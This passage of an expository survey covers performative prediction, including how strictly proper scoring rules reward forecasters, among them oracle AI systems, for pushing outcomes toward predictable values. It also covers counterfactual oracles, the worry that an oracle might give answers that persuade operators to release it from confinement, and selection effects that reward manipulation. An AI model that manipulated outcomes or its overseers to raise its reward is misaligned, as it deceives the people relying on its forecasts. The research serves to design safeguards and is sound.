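Supporters of the optimal model can reply that the bank should count the burden in its loss, but this works only if the bank can measure the burden and wants to count it. The bank sees an applicant's final score of 80 but not the effort behind it, and a lender that profits from defaults has no reason to penalize them. Steering can also benefit the people steered. Podimata distinguishes gaming from improvement, as when a student studies harder to meet an admission standard. An institution that anticipates the response can choose criteria that reward studying more than switching to a school where it is easier to rank highly.

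Stable models affect people too. The bank's stable forecast of 10% causes four more defaults per hundred borrowers than a forecast of zero. In the cutoff example, 80 is both stable and optimal, so a bank that insists on stability may still choose the stable cutoff that burdens people most. Someone who prefers stability can answer that a bank that only refits its model isn't searching for profitable ways to change its borrowers. This is a reason to distrust such a search when the bank's interests conflict with the borrowers', but it doesn't make the stable model better for them.

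The possible gain from steering depends on the institution's power over people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under suitable conditions, this gain is at most proportional to the average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. A firm without this power can reduce its loss only by learning, and they compare it to a small seller who has to accept the market price.

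## Scoring rules when the forecast moves the outcome

The bank makes its own forecasts and bears its own losses, but often one party makes a forecast and another pays for it, as when a ministry consults an economist or a newspaper buys predictions from an AI company. The client can't see what the forecaster believes, but can choose a payment rule that makes honesty most profitable for the forecaster.

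A *scoring rule* pays an amount S(p, i) that depends on the announced probabilities p and on the outcome i that then occurs. A forecaster who believes that the true probabilities are q expects to receive

S(p, q) = sum over outcomes i of qᵢ × S(p, i).

The rule is *proper* if announcing q always earns her at least as much as any other forecast, and *strictly proper* if it always earns her more.

Not every sensible-looking rule qualifies. Suppose the client simply pays the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If she thinks rain has a 60% chance, announcing 60% earns her 0.52 on average, but announcing 100% earns 0.60. The *quadratic* rule corrects this by subtracting |p|², the sum of the squared announced probabilities:

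S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − |p|², which gives S(p, q) = 2p·q − |p|².

Announcing 60% now scores 0.52, and announcing 100% scores only 0.20. With two outcomes, this score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so it ranks forecasts as the bank's loss did. The *logarithmic* rule gives a score of log pᵢ, which is minus infinity if something happens that the forecaster had declared impossible. Language models learn to predict text by minimizing the negative of this score.

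Both rules are strictly proper, provided that announcing the forecast does not change q. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that most work on scoring rules assumes this without saying so, though John McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956.

### An economist who exaggerates

Oesterheld and colleagues drop the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In their model, announcing a forecast p makes the true probabilities f(p), and the forecaster knows the function f but the client doesn't. An honest forecaster still believes her forecast after announcing it, so the honest reports are the self-confirming ones, where f(p) = p.

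Take an economist who forecasts the chance of a recession. Firms cut investment when she sounds gloomy, so each percentage point she adds to her forecast adds 0.4 points to the true probability. Her self-confirming forecast is 60%, which makes the true probability 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6) when she announces p. Under the quadratic rule she can expect these scores:

| Announced chance of recession | True chance | Expected score |
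|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.532 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.520 |

Her best announcement is 80%, although she knows the true chance will then be 68%. Even announcing a 100% chance of recession would give her the same expected score as an honest forecast.

The quadratic score splits into a reward for predictability and a penalty for inaccuracy, much as squared error did for the biased coin:

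S(p, q) = |q|² − |p − q|².

The economist incurs a penalty of 0.029 by announcing 80% instead of 60%, but raises the first term from 0.520 to 0.565. Her forecast, like the coin's optimal model, exaggerates the distance from ½ because an event is easier to predict when its probability is further from ½. If the self-confirming forecast were 40%, she would announce 20%.

Boeken and colleagues point out that the score under any proper rule splits in this way. Switching to another proper rule therefore changes how much the economist exaggerates but doesn't remove the motive to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic rule, the economist would announce about 73%, and the true chance would then be 65%.

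### Why strictly proper rules reward dishonesty

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) used a model with two outcomes and particular forms of influence, and found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues later proved this for every strictly proper rule.

Let G(q) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the true probabilities are q. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the graph of G curves upward. For example, suppose the chance of rain is either 20% or 80%, with equal odds, and the forecaster learns which before she announces a probability. She must score better on average by announcing the true chance than by announcing 50% in both cases, so the average of G(0.2) and G(0.8) is higher than G(0.5). Because G always curves upward, it can't be constant. An honest forecaster therefore expects a higher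 score at some probabilities than at others, and if she can influence the probabilities, she has a reason to move them to where G is higher.

The proof starts from an extreme case in which the true probability always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then self-confirming, and some score higher than a forecast of 60%. Now suppose the true probability moves slightly less than the forecast does, so that 60% is the only self-confirming forecast left. The scores barely change, so the forecaster still prefers one of the others. For example, if the true probability moves 0.9 points for each point the forecast moves away from 60%, announcing 90% makes the true probability 87%. That forecast scores 0.772 on average under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.520 for the honest forecast of 60%.

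These are more than isolated counterexamples. With two outcomes and smooth functions, a score-maximizing forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has to satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p),

where f′ is the forecast's influence at p, G′ is the slope of G and G″ is its curvature. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the forecast happens to have no influence at that point or G happens to be level there, and a curve like G is level at one point at most. For the quadratic and logarithmic rules that point is ½. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, for any number of outcomes, that if f is a smooth function drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the chance that a score-maximizing forecast is also self-confirming is zero. The theorem doesn't cover forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly zero.

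### How large the error can be

Under the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the economist's error is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. In general, the error is at most εB, where ε is the sensitivity of f and B is the largest absolute value of G′/G″. For the quadratic rule B is ½, so if the sensitivity is 0.2, the forecast can be wrong by at most ten percentage points. The logarithmic rule has a smaller bound, with a B of about 0.22.

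A second bound limits how far the report is from the self-confirming forecast. If that distance is d, moving the announcement by d moves the truth by at most εd, so the error is at least (1 − ε)d. When ε is below 1, it follows that d ≤ error/(1 − ε). For the economist, the bound is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, exactly the distance from 60% to 80%.

Under the quadratic rule, small changes in influence can matter a great deal. If the economist's influence were 0.45 instead of 0.4, she would announce that a recession was certain, when its true chance would be 78%. The logarithmic rule never leads to such false certainty, because its penalty for a wrong claim of certainty is infinite. When influence is very strong, the error shrinks again because the announcement pulls the true chance close to it. At an influence of 0.9, she would still announce 100%, but she would be only four points off.

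### Accuracy at the price of uneven stakes

Since the error depends on the ratio of slope to curvature, a client can reduce it by choosing a rule whose G has high curvature relative to its slope. If G′(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K at every p, so the client can make the error as small as she likes by raising K. With K = 40, the economist announces 61.7% and the true chance is 60.7%. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules like this to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on the sensitivity, for any chosen error level there is a proper rule that keeps the error below it.

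Such a rule penalizes misreports much more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With K = 40, the penalty for a misreport of a given size is nearly 800 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and nearly 500 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. Halving the permitted error means doubling K, which squares these ratios. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained on the rule might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large.

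They also prove that every rule this accurate has exponentially uneven stakes. Keeping the error at or below one percentage point when the influence is 0.4 requires G″ to be at least 40 times as large as G′. Since G″ is the rate at which the slope G′ grows, the slope must grow at least exponentially.

### Three or more outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove geometrically that, with three outcomes, some error remains whichever proper scoring rule the client picks. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and each corner gives one outcome probability 1. G is the height of a surface that rises toward the triangle's edges. The forecaster gains if the true probabilities move to a point where G is higher.

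Now suppose that she can push the truth uphill by shifting her announcement sideways, along a contour line. The shift makes her forecast inaccurate, but this greatly lowers her score only where the contour bends sharply. Some contour always encloses a sizeable part of the triangle, and a line around a large area can't bend sharply everywhere. So for any rule the client chooses, there is some pattern of influence that lets the forecaster gain by shifting her announcement where the contour bends gently. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so she can't move sideways.

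The theorem leaves open whether other scoring rules could do much better than the quadratic rule. When sensitivity is low, the proof shows only that the error is at least about 0.013 times the sensitivity, while the quadratic rule's bound for three outcomes is 0.82 times the sensitivity.

To see what errors are typical under the quadratic rule, Oesterheld and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of forecasts with five outcomes. For each simulation, they drew five random probability distributions, one per outcome. If the forecaster declared an outcome certain, the true distribution was the one drawn for that outcome. For any other forecast, it was the average of the five, weighted by the announced probabilities. They abandoned 52 simulations that took more than two minutes to solve.

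In the other 948 runs, the score-maximizing forecast was on average 0.100 from the truth and 0.152 from the self-confirming forecast. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, so a forecaster who overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven is about 0.100 from the truth. The distance from the truth was below 0.042 in a quarter of the runs and above 0.138 in another quarter. Its correlation with the sensitivity was only 0.31. The position of the self-confirming forecast mattered somewhat more, and errors tended to be larger when that forecast was far from an even split among the outcomes.

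Forecasts strongly affected outcomes in these worlds. The trend line that Oesterheld and colleagues fitted implies an average sensitivity of about 0.56, which is higher than in the economist example. We can therefore learn little from the simulation about the errors to expect from a forecaster with a small audience.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

The bounds on the error assume some limit on how sharply the true probability changes with the forecast. Without such a limit, no ordinary scoring rule is proper in general unless it always gives the same score. Boeken and colleagues prove this even for conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each action people might take in response.

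If a forecast affects the outcome only through a minister's choice between two programmes, a conditional forecast always has a correct answer, because the chance of success under each programme doesn't depend on the forecast. But the forecaster may still score better with a false forecast. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from Othman and Sandholm, one option would succeed half the time and the other a quarter of the time, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the better option and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the better option would succeed only 20% of the time, the decision-maker picks the worse one, so the false forecast is never tested. The forecaster is scored only on her correct forecast of 25% for the worse option, which has an expected squared error of 0.19.

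### The bank run

Honesty may also leave the most important question open. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the system announces a probability p, the true probability is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are self-confirming. The quadratic rule gives these scores:

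| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A system that maximizes its score announces that a run is certain, and one then almost always happens. No other forecast scores as high.

If the newspaper could limit the system to honest forecasts, the rule would reward 10% and 90% equally, so it would not favour the forecast that probably saves the bank. A strictly proper rule can never reward 60% the most, because G curves upward and 60% lies between the other two. An exponential rule breaks the tie. The system does best near 90% if G rises with the probability of a run, and near 10% if the newspaper reverses the rule so that G falls. The newspaper could choose the reversed rule, but it would have to know in advance which self-confirming forecasts exist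 and which is best for the public.

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote with *oracle AI* in mind, a proposed system that answers questions and pursues no goals of its own. They would prefer a system that doesn't consider its influence at all, because one that selects among honest forecasts by their score still decides what happens to the bank. Some training methods produce honest forecasts without rewarding influence, but which forecast the system reaches then depends on accidents such as the starting point. Another precaution is to use such a system only for questions that have a single self-confirming answer, if that answer is desirable.

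### Beliefs that affect their own truth

The economist can announce 80% while privately believing 68%. Philosophers have studied a harder case, in which the belief itself changes the facts. *Epistemic decision theory* treats adopting a belief somewhat like choosing an act, with accuracy, measured by a proper scoring rule, as the payoff. In 2013 Hilary Greaves tested this approach on a series of puzzles.

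In one example, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed, so every degree of confidence is self-confirming. Under the quadratic rule, certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally accurate, and 50% confidence is the least accurate.

Another puzzle offers a bribe. A child is playing in front of Emily, in plain view. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her degree of belief that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x. When Emily believes her eyes, each child's appearance is a coin toss that she can't predict. If she manages to believe that there is no child in front of her, all ten are sure to come out, and she can predict that perfectly. In total squared error:

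| What Emily believes | Her expected error | Lowest expected error of any beliefs, given what the children then do |
|---|---|---|
| The child is there, and each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No child is there, and all the others will come out | 1 | 0 |

Emily's beliefs are more accurate overall if she denies what she sees. Under the logarithmic rule, outright denial carries an infinite penalty because it means being certain of a falsehood, but a belief of about 6% in what she sees would still score better than certainty. Greaves concluded that the pursuit of accuracy alone can't capture what makes a belief rational.

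Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, reply that Greaves's argument conflates evaluating the act of adopting a belief with evaluating the belief itself. The act is good or bad according to what it causes, whereas the belief is a state that should fit the world as it is. They compare beliefs to the detective's record in an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, his action is wrong, but if the detective then writes down butter, the record is wrong. If Emily takes the bribe, she can see that other beliefs would fit the world better than hers, so her state is irrational even though adopting it was the best way to become accurate.

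In the terms of performative prediction, the bribe is optimal and the honest belief is stable. Konek and Levinstein in effect defend stability as the standard for beliefs, because they think a belief should fit the facts rather than bring them about. That answers Greaves's puzzle but doesn't help the economist's client, because an announcement is an act, and the economist who says 80% may hold perfectly rational beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Greaves's examples of knowingly adopting false beliefs involve several propositions, whereas their own results need only a single yes-or-no question.

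Requiring beliefs to be self-confirming also doesn't tell Bob what to believe, since every degree of confidence meets that requirement. Fixed-point decision theory, which Scott Garrabrant and others developed, adds a second step. The agent first rules out every belief that isn't self-confirming, then chooses the remaining belief with the best consequences. By this rule, Bob should be certain that he will make it across and the newspaper should forecast a 10% chance of a run, and neither has to believe or say anything false.

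The agent needs to know which beliefs are self-confirming, and it may not learn this from experience. Suppose the newspaper has settled on forecasts of 90%, and its analysts think that no other forecast could come true. Runs happen 90% of the time, as they expect, so they never see evidence that they are wrong. Sargent's government was stuck with high inflation in the same way. Experience can also drive a forecaster away from a self-confirming forecast, such as 60% in this example. If the newspaper announces 65%, the true chance is 66%, so its analysts raise the forecast slightly, and repeated corrections take it up to 90%. If it starts at 55%, corrections take it down to 10%. Corrections can't reach 60% here, and in another example the forecast they can't reach could be the one with the best consequences.

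## Training and evaluation schemes that remove the incentive to influence outcomes

Under any strictly proper scoring rule, an economist who forecasts recessions can raise her expected score by changing the probability of a recession as well as by reporting it accurately. A client who wants an honest forecast can instead change how the economist learns, when she is scored, or whom she is scored against, so that she no longer gains by influencing the outcome.

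### Holding the outcome fixed

A forecast p affects the expected score in two ways, because p is what the rule scores and it also changes the true probability f(p). With two outcomes, a small increase in p changes the expected score at the rate

G″(p) × (f(p) − p) + G′(p) × f′(p),

where G is again the score an honest forecaster expects. The first term rewards correcting the forecast's error. The second rewards moving the truth toward probabilities at which honest forecasts score well.

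A learning method that treats f(p) as fixed while it adjusts p drops the second term. Since G″ is positive, the first term is zero only where f(p) = p, so the method can settle only on a self-confirming forecast, or at 0% or 100% if it gets stuck at the edge. The economist's score is highest at a forecast of 80%, where the two terms, −0.48 and +0.48, cancel. Without the second term, she would keep lowering her forecast until it reached 60%.

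Repeated retraining holds the outcome fixed in this way, and so does much ordinary machine learning. The model makes a forecast, the trainer records what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the model to score better on that recorded outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average adjustment equals the first term. But other standard algorithms also include the second term. If a trainer tries various forecasts and reinforces those that score well, as in much of reinforcement learning, the scores include the benefits of influence and the system learns to forecast 80%.

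The first term depends on the forecast's error and on the curvature of G, but not on how high G is. The method therefore doesn't favor self-confirming forecasts with higher scores, and where it ends up depends on where it starts. In the bank-run example, corrections lead to 10% if the newspaper starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above. A system that ends up at 90% has no incentive to cause a run, but a run is almost as likely as if it had one. The newspaper could choose a safe starting point only if it knew roughly where the dividing line was.

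No-regret learning can also lead to honest forecasts under a suitable definition of regret. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the forecaster with a rival who hears each announcement, knows how the world will respond to it, and is scored on the same outcomes. If the forecaster announces p, the rival's best forecast is f(p), so under the quadratic rule the average regret is the average squared distance between p and f(p). This regret shrinks to zero only if the forecasts become accurate. The standard is stricter than Farina and Perdomo's, whose fixed alternatives couldn't depend on which model the learner had drawn. In the example of the doctors with a 50% cutoff, every forecast is at least 50 points from the truth, so no algorithm can meet the stricter standard.

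A prediction market can weaken the incentive by dividing influence among many people. Suppose that firms react to the average forecast of n traders, and each trader receives the quadratic score for her own forecast. Each trader then has only 1/n of the economist's influence. If they all have the same information, the equilibrium forecasts are:

| Number of traders | Forecast | True chance of recession |
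|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 60.07% | 60.03% |

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for markets in which every trader has little weight. A large trader, or a group of small ones acting together, would regain the incentive to exaggerate.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the more pessimistic assumption that an oracle AI could find an answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement, and would give that answer if doing so increased its reward. The paper's *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer.

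After the oracle answers a question, a random device usually does nothing. The oracle then receives a reward of zero, its operators shut it down, and only afterwards do they read the answer. Occasionally the device triggers an *erasure*. People never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule. If F is the quantity in question and E is an erasure, the best answer is

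the expected value of F, given E.

The answer can't change this value, because nobody reads the answer when E happens. The usual argument for proper scoring rules therefore applies again, and a manipulative answer doesn't improve the score.

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer were not published, so publishing the answer can make it wrong. Suppose the chance of a recession is 55% when nobody publishes a forecast. The oracle would forecast 55%, but the chance would rise to 58% once firms read the forecast.

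In a small experiment to illustrate the gap, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the companies' profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from the erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 if the prediction was erased earned 7.8 when investors saw the network's prediction of 6. The self-confirming prediction would have been 10.5.

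The scheme also needs a lot of data. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, a client has to ask 10,000 questions to get 100 scored answers, and has to do without those 100. The client also has to make sure that the outcome is still measured after an erasure. For example, an oracle's predictions about whether a medical treatment will work are useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the prediction is erased.

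Predicting what would happen if no one read the prediction is more useful for some questions than others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. A flood authority can use a forecast of what will happen if it does nothing, but this kind of forecast is less useful to an investor who wants to know what a company will actually earn.

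Erasing an answer can also affect the outcome. If a newspaper publishes a forecast of bank runs every morning, readers may panic on the day it is missing, and the oracle would then be predicting the effects of the missing forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first one has to predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for planning. No real answers are lost, but the method relies on that model being right about what happens when nobody reads them.

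Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. The list limits how the oracle can influence outcomes but doesn't remove the incentive, because people read the answer and the oracle can still prefer one that makes itself true. The proposal suits questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

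### Forecasts conditional on a decision

A forecast often affects the outcome only through somebody's decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score, because the patients then receive no extra care and most of them die, as the forecast suggests.

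The hospital could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each decision, and choose the decision with the lower risk. But, as in the earlier example from Othman and Sandholm, the forecaster can gain by lying about the option that the hospital then rejects. Under the quadratic rule, she expects a score of 0.68 if she honestly reports a risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If she raises the second figure to 95%, the hospital withholds the care and she expects 0.82.

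Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no *symmetric* scoring rule solves this problem for a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, including the ones the decision-maker prefers. A hospital could get around this result by paying the forecaster for every survivor, but it would then have to put a value on every outcome that matters. That is hard in general, and one reason to want forecasts is to avoid giving an AI system a goal of this kind.

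### Randomized decisions

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, keep the scoring rule neutral and randomize the decision. Every option a must have some probability d(a) of being chosen, and the payment for a forecast about the chosen option is

ordinary score ÷ d(a).

The forecaster receives this payment with probability d(a), so the two factors cancel. Her expected total is the sum of her ordinary scores on all the options, so she gains nothing by changing how likely each option is to be chosen.

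In their example, a manager chooses between two developers. A market currently gives A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%, and the market pays her for improving on the current forecasts. If the manager hires whoever has the higher forecast, the expert earns nothing by reporting honestly, because B gets the job and her improvement concerns A. She does better to report 70% for A but claim that B's chance is only 65%. The manager then hires A, and under the quadratic rule she expects a gain of 0.02.

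Now suppose the manager hires the better-looking candidate with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%, and scales the payments accordingly. If the expert is honest, she earns 0.02 on average. If she tells the lie about B, she still earns 0.02 on average for her forecast about A but loses 0.045 on her forecast about B, so lying leaves her worse off.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment rule can make honest reporting strictly best only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire B, two experts who disagree only about B expect the same payment from any given report, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own view. This requirement is a problem when some options are terrible, since a hospital can't withhold care at random to keep its forecasters honest. If a bad option is instead given a probability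 of one in a thousand, the payments for it are a thousand times the ordinary score, and the decision-maker's possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson removes the incentive without randomizing. At least two forecasters make conditional forecasts, and each receives

her own score − the average score of the others,

all on the decision actually taken. These payments always add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the hospital toward a more predictable outcome, her rivals' scores rise as much as hers, and the gain cancels.

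The theorem also requires a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. In the main version, the hospital judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone has made for it, then takes the option that looks best. Hudson proves that it is then an equilibrium for everyone to forecast honestly. In any other equilibrium, the hospital still takes the option it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecast for that option is honest.

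The proof shows that when a forecaster tells a harmful lie, a rival can outscore her by telling the truth. Suppose both forecasters say that patients face a 95% risk with extra care, so the hospital withholds it. Each receives a reward of zero. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital believes the more favourable forecast and provides the care, and her score is 1.125 higher than her rival's. Now suppose that one forecaster claims a 5% risk without extra care, while the other reports the true 90%. The hospital believes the 5% figure and withholds the care, but the honest forecaster scores 1.445 higher.

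The incentive to forecast honestly is weaker for the options not taken. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about them, but she also loses nothing if the lie is small. If a hospital always chose an option on which the forecasters disagree, honesty would be strictly better for every option, but a little noise in one forecast could lead to an arbitrary decision. Hudson's more practical suggestion is to randomize only among options the hospital would accept, which secures honest forecasts for all of those options.

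Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this form create an incentive for honest conditional forecasts. Such an incentive is therefore unlikely to arise by accident.

The most demanding assumption is that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose the rival knows nothing and always says 50%, and the hospital averages the two forecasts (a rule that also works when both forecasters know the truth). The rival's score is always 0.5, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best for the informed forecaster, who gets 0.18 by being honest and 0.32 by lying about the extra care. The theorem also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes only through the decision. It would not help the economist's client, because thousands of firms respond to her forecast, and no single decision-maker can list their responses as options.

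A choice between two options can also be too coarse. A diner who asks only about restaurants leaves the forecaster free to influence which dish he orders, so he should describe his options in detail. The list of options could then be enormous, but Hudson shows that the number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with its length.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with a high expected value. The training deliberately rewarded influence by taking account of how each forecast changed the decision. The model trained without any remedy became more accurate than any other model on the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the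 decision-maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures of accuracy, as did the decision-maker's results.

One version of the zero-sum training paired the model with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The difference between their scores is then zero for every action, so the model gains nothing by changing the decision, and training adjusts the model almost as if it ignored influence. In another version, the two forecasts differed slightly because the training switched off random parts of the network for each. This version was better at correcting a model that had already learned to manipulate, and it did significantly better than training that ignored influence. The slight disagreements didn't bring dishonesty back, which is mildly reassuring about the theorem's main assumption, though the simulation is small and both forecasts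 came from the same model.

### When selection restores the incentive

All these schemes specify what to reward the forecaster for. Engineers also choose among models, training settings and algorithms, and these choices can reward influence even if the training doesn't. Suppose a ministry trains twenty forecasting systems by a method that ignores influence, but a quirk in one system's settings makes it announce an 80% chance of recession instead of 60%. That system will score 0.536 on average and the honest ones 0.520, so the ministry will keep the system that exaggerates if it selects the one with the best record.

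Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this effect experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner could do better by following it but doesn't learn to. They asked whether changing the training procedure while keeping the same performance measure could reveal the incentive to change future data.

In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so forecasting zero for both is best on any single round. But if the model forecasts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next round and so easy to predict. A model that optimizes only for the current round should not give up accuracy now to make the next round easier.

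The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent's previous move is already fixed, and defecting now earns 0.5 more whatever that move was, much as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem earns $1,000 more. But an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent was set to maximize only its immediate reward, so it was supposed to defect.

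With ordinary training, the learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. *Population-based training* trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this added, large populations often failed the tests, especially when the replacements were frequent. They sacrificed current performance for better data later, although each learner was still trained only on its performance in the current round.

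An outer loop that measured performance over a longer period would favour such behaviour, but the failures occurred even when the selection step used a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time, so it is probably in the better row of the table. An evidential decision theorist would cite this correlation as a reason to cooperate, whereas the selection procedure favours cooperation without any reasoning.

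The same effect appeared without an outer loop in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time, although it was set to give no weight to future rewards. Its cooperative moves had mostly followed other cooperative moves, which made cooperation look better than it was in any given round. Without a special starting point, the agent always learned to defect.

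Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. The researchers designed the simulation so that such changes could happen, so their size in the simulation isn't evidence of their size on real sites.

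Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner improves its future data, a competitor gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the learner that made the improvement. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its level without selection, though with ten learners and very frequent replacement, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, swapping made no clear difference. The copies of the site grew different as their users changed, so a learner adapted to one copy was poorly suited to the next.

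Hudson lists other ways a forecaster could come to seek influence. A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, even if its training never rewarded influence. It is also uncertain whether a model trained only on historical records would seek influence, because its forecasts could not affect those outcomes. On such records, a model that fits the past as well as possible behaves the same as one that chooses forecasts that will score well. Their behaviour differs only when people begin to act on the forecasts.

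## Reinforcement learning when the environment responds to the policy

A forecast affects events only through what people do with it, whereas a self-driving car acts directly, and each action helps determine the situations it encounters next. Engineers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy that earns more reward.

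In a Markov decision process, the agent is in one of S states at each step and takes one of A actions. Its reward and the probabilities of the next states depend only on that state and action. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total reward. If no reward exceeds 1, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

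Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy as well. Let V(π, π′) be the value of following policy π′ in the environment that deploying π produces. This is the counterpart of DPR(θ, θ′), except that higher is better. A policy π is performatively stable if

V(π, π) ≥ V(π, π′) for every policy π′,

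and performatively optimal if

V(π, π) ≥ V(π′, π′) for every policy π′.

### A car that lets everyone in

Take the careful car again, with made-up figures. It has the right of way at a series of junctions, but other drivers sometimes cut in front of it. The car can let such a driver in, which costs it 1 minute, or keep going, which costs 1.5 minutes on average if one counts the risk of a collision. If drivers know that it lets them in with probability c, they cut in at a share 0.2 + 0.6c of junctions. The average delay per junction, in minutes, is then:

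| Policy that drivers have learned | Delay if the car always lets them in | Delay if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| Always lets them in | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Never lets them in | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Letting drivers in gives the shorter delay in each row, so the stable policy is to always let them in. This results in a delay of 0.8 minutes, but the optimal policy, which is to never let them in, results in only 0.3 minutes. The policy changes how often the car is in the state where someone has cut in, while the delay from each action in a given row stays the same.

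Mandal and colleagues give an even smaller example, in which only the rewards respond to the policy. There is one state, and the policy takes action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b, where ε is positive. Whenever θ is above zero, b has the higher reward, so the only stable policy always takes b and receives ½ per step. The optimal policy takes the worse action with probability ¼ because this raises the reward for b, and it receives ½ + ε/8 per step on average.

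### Retraining over visit frequencies

Mandal and colleagues study repeated retraining, with policies in place of predictive models. To analyse it they describe a policy by its visit frequencies. For each state s and action a, d(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s, with later visits discounted. The value of the policy is then a simple sum,

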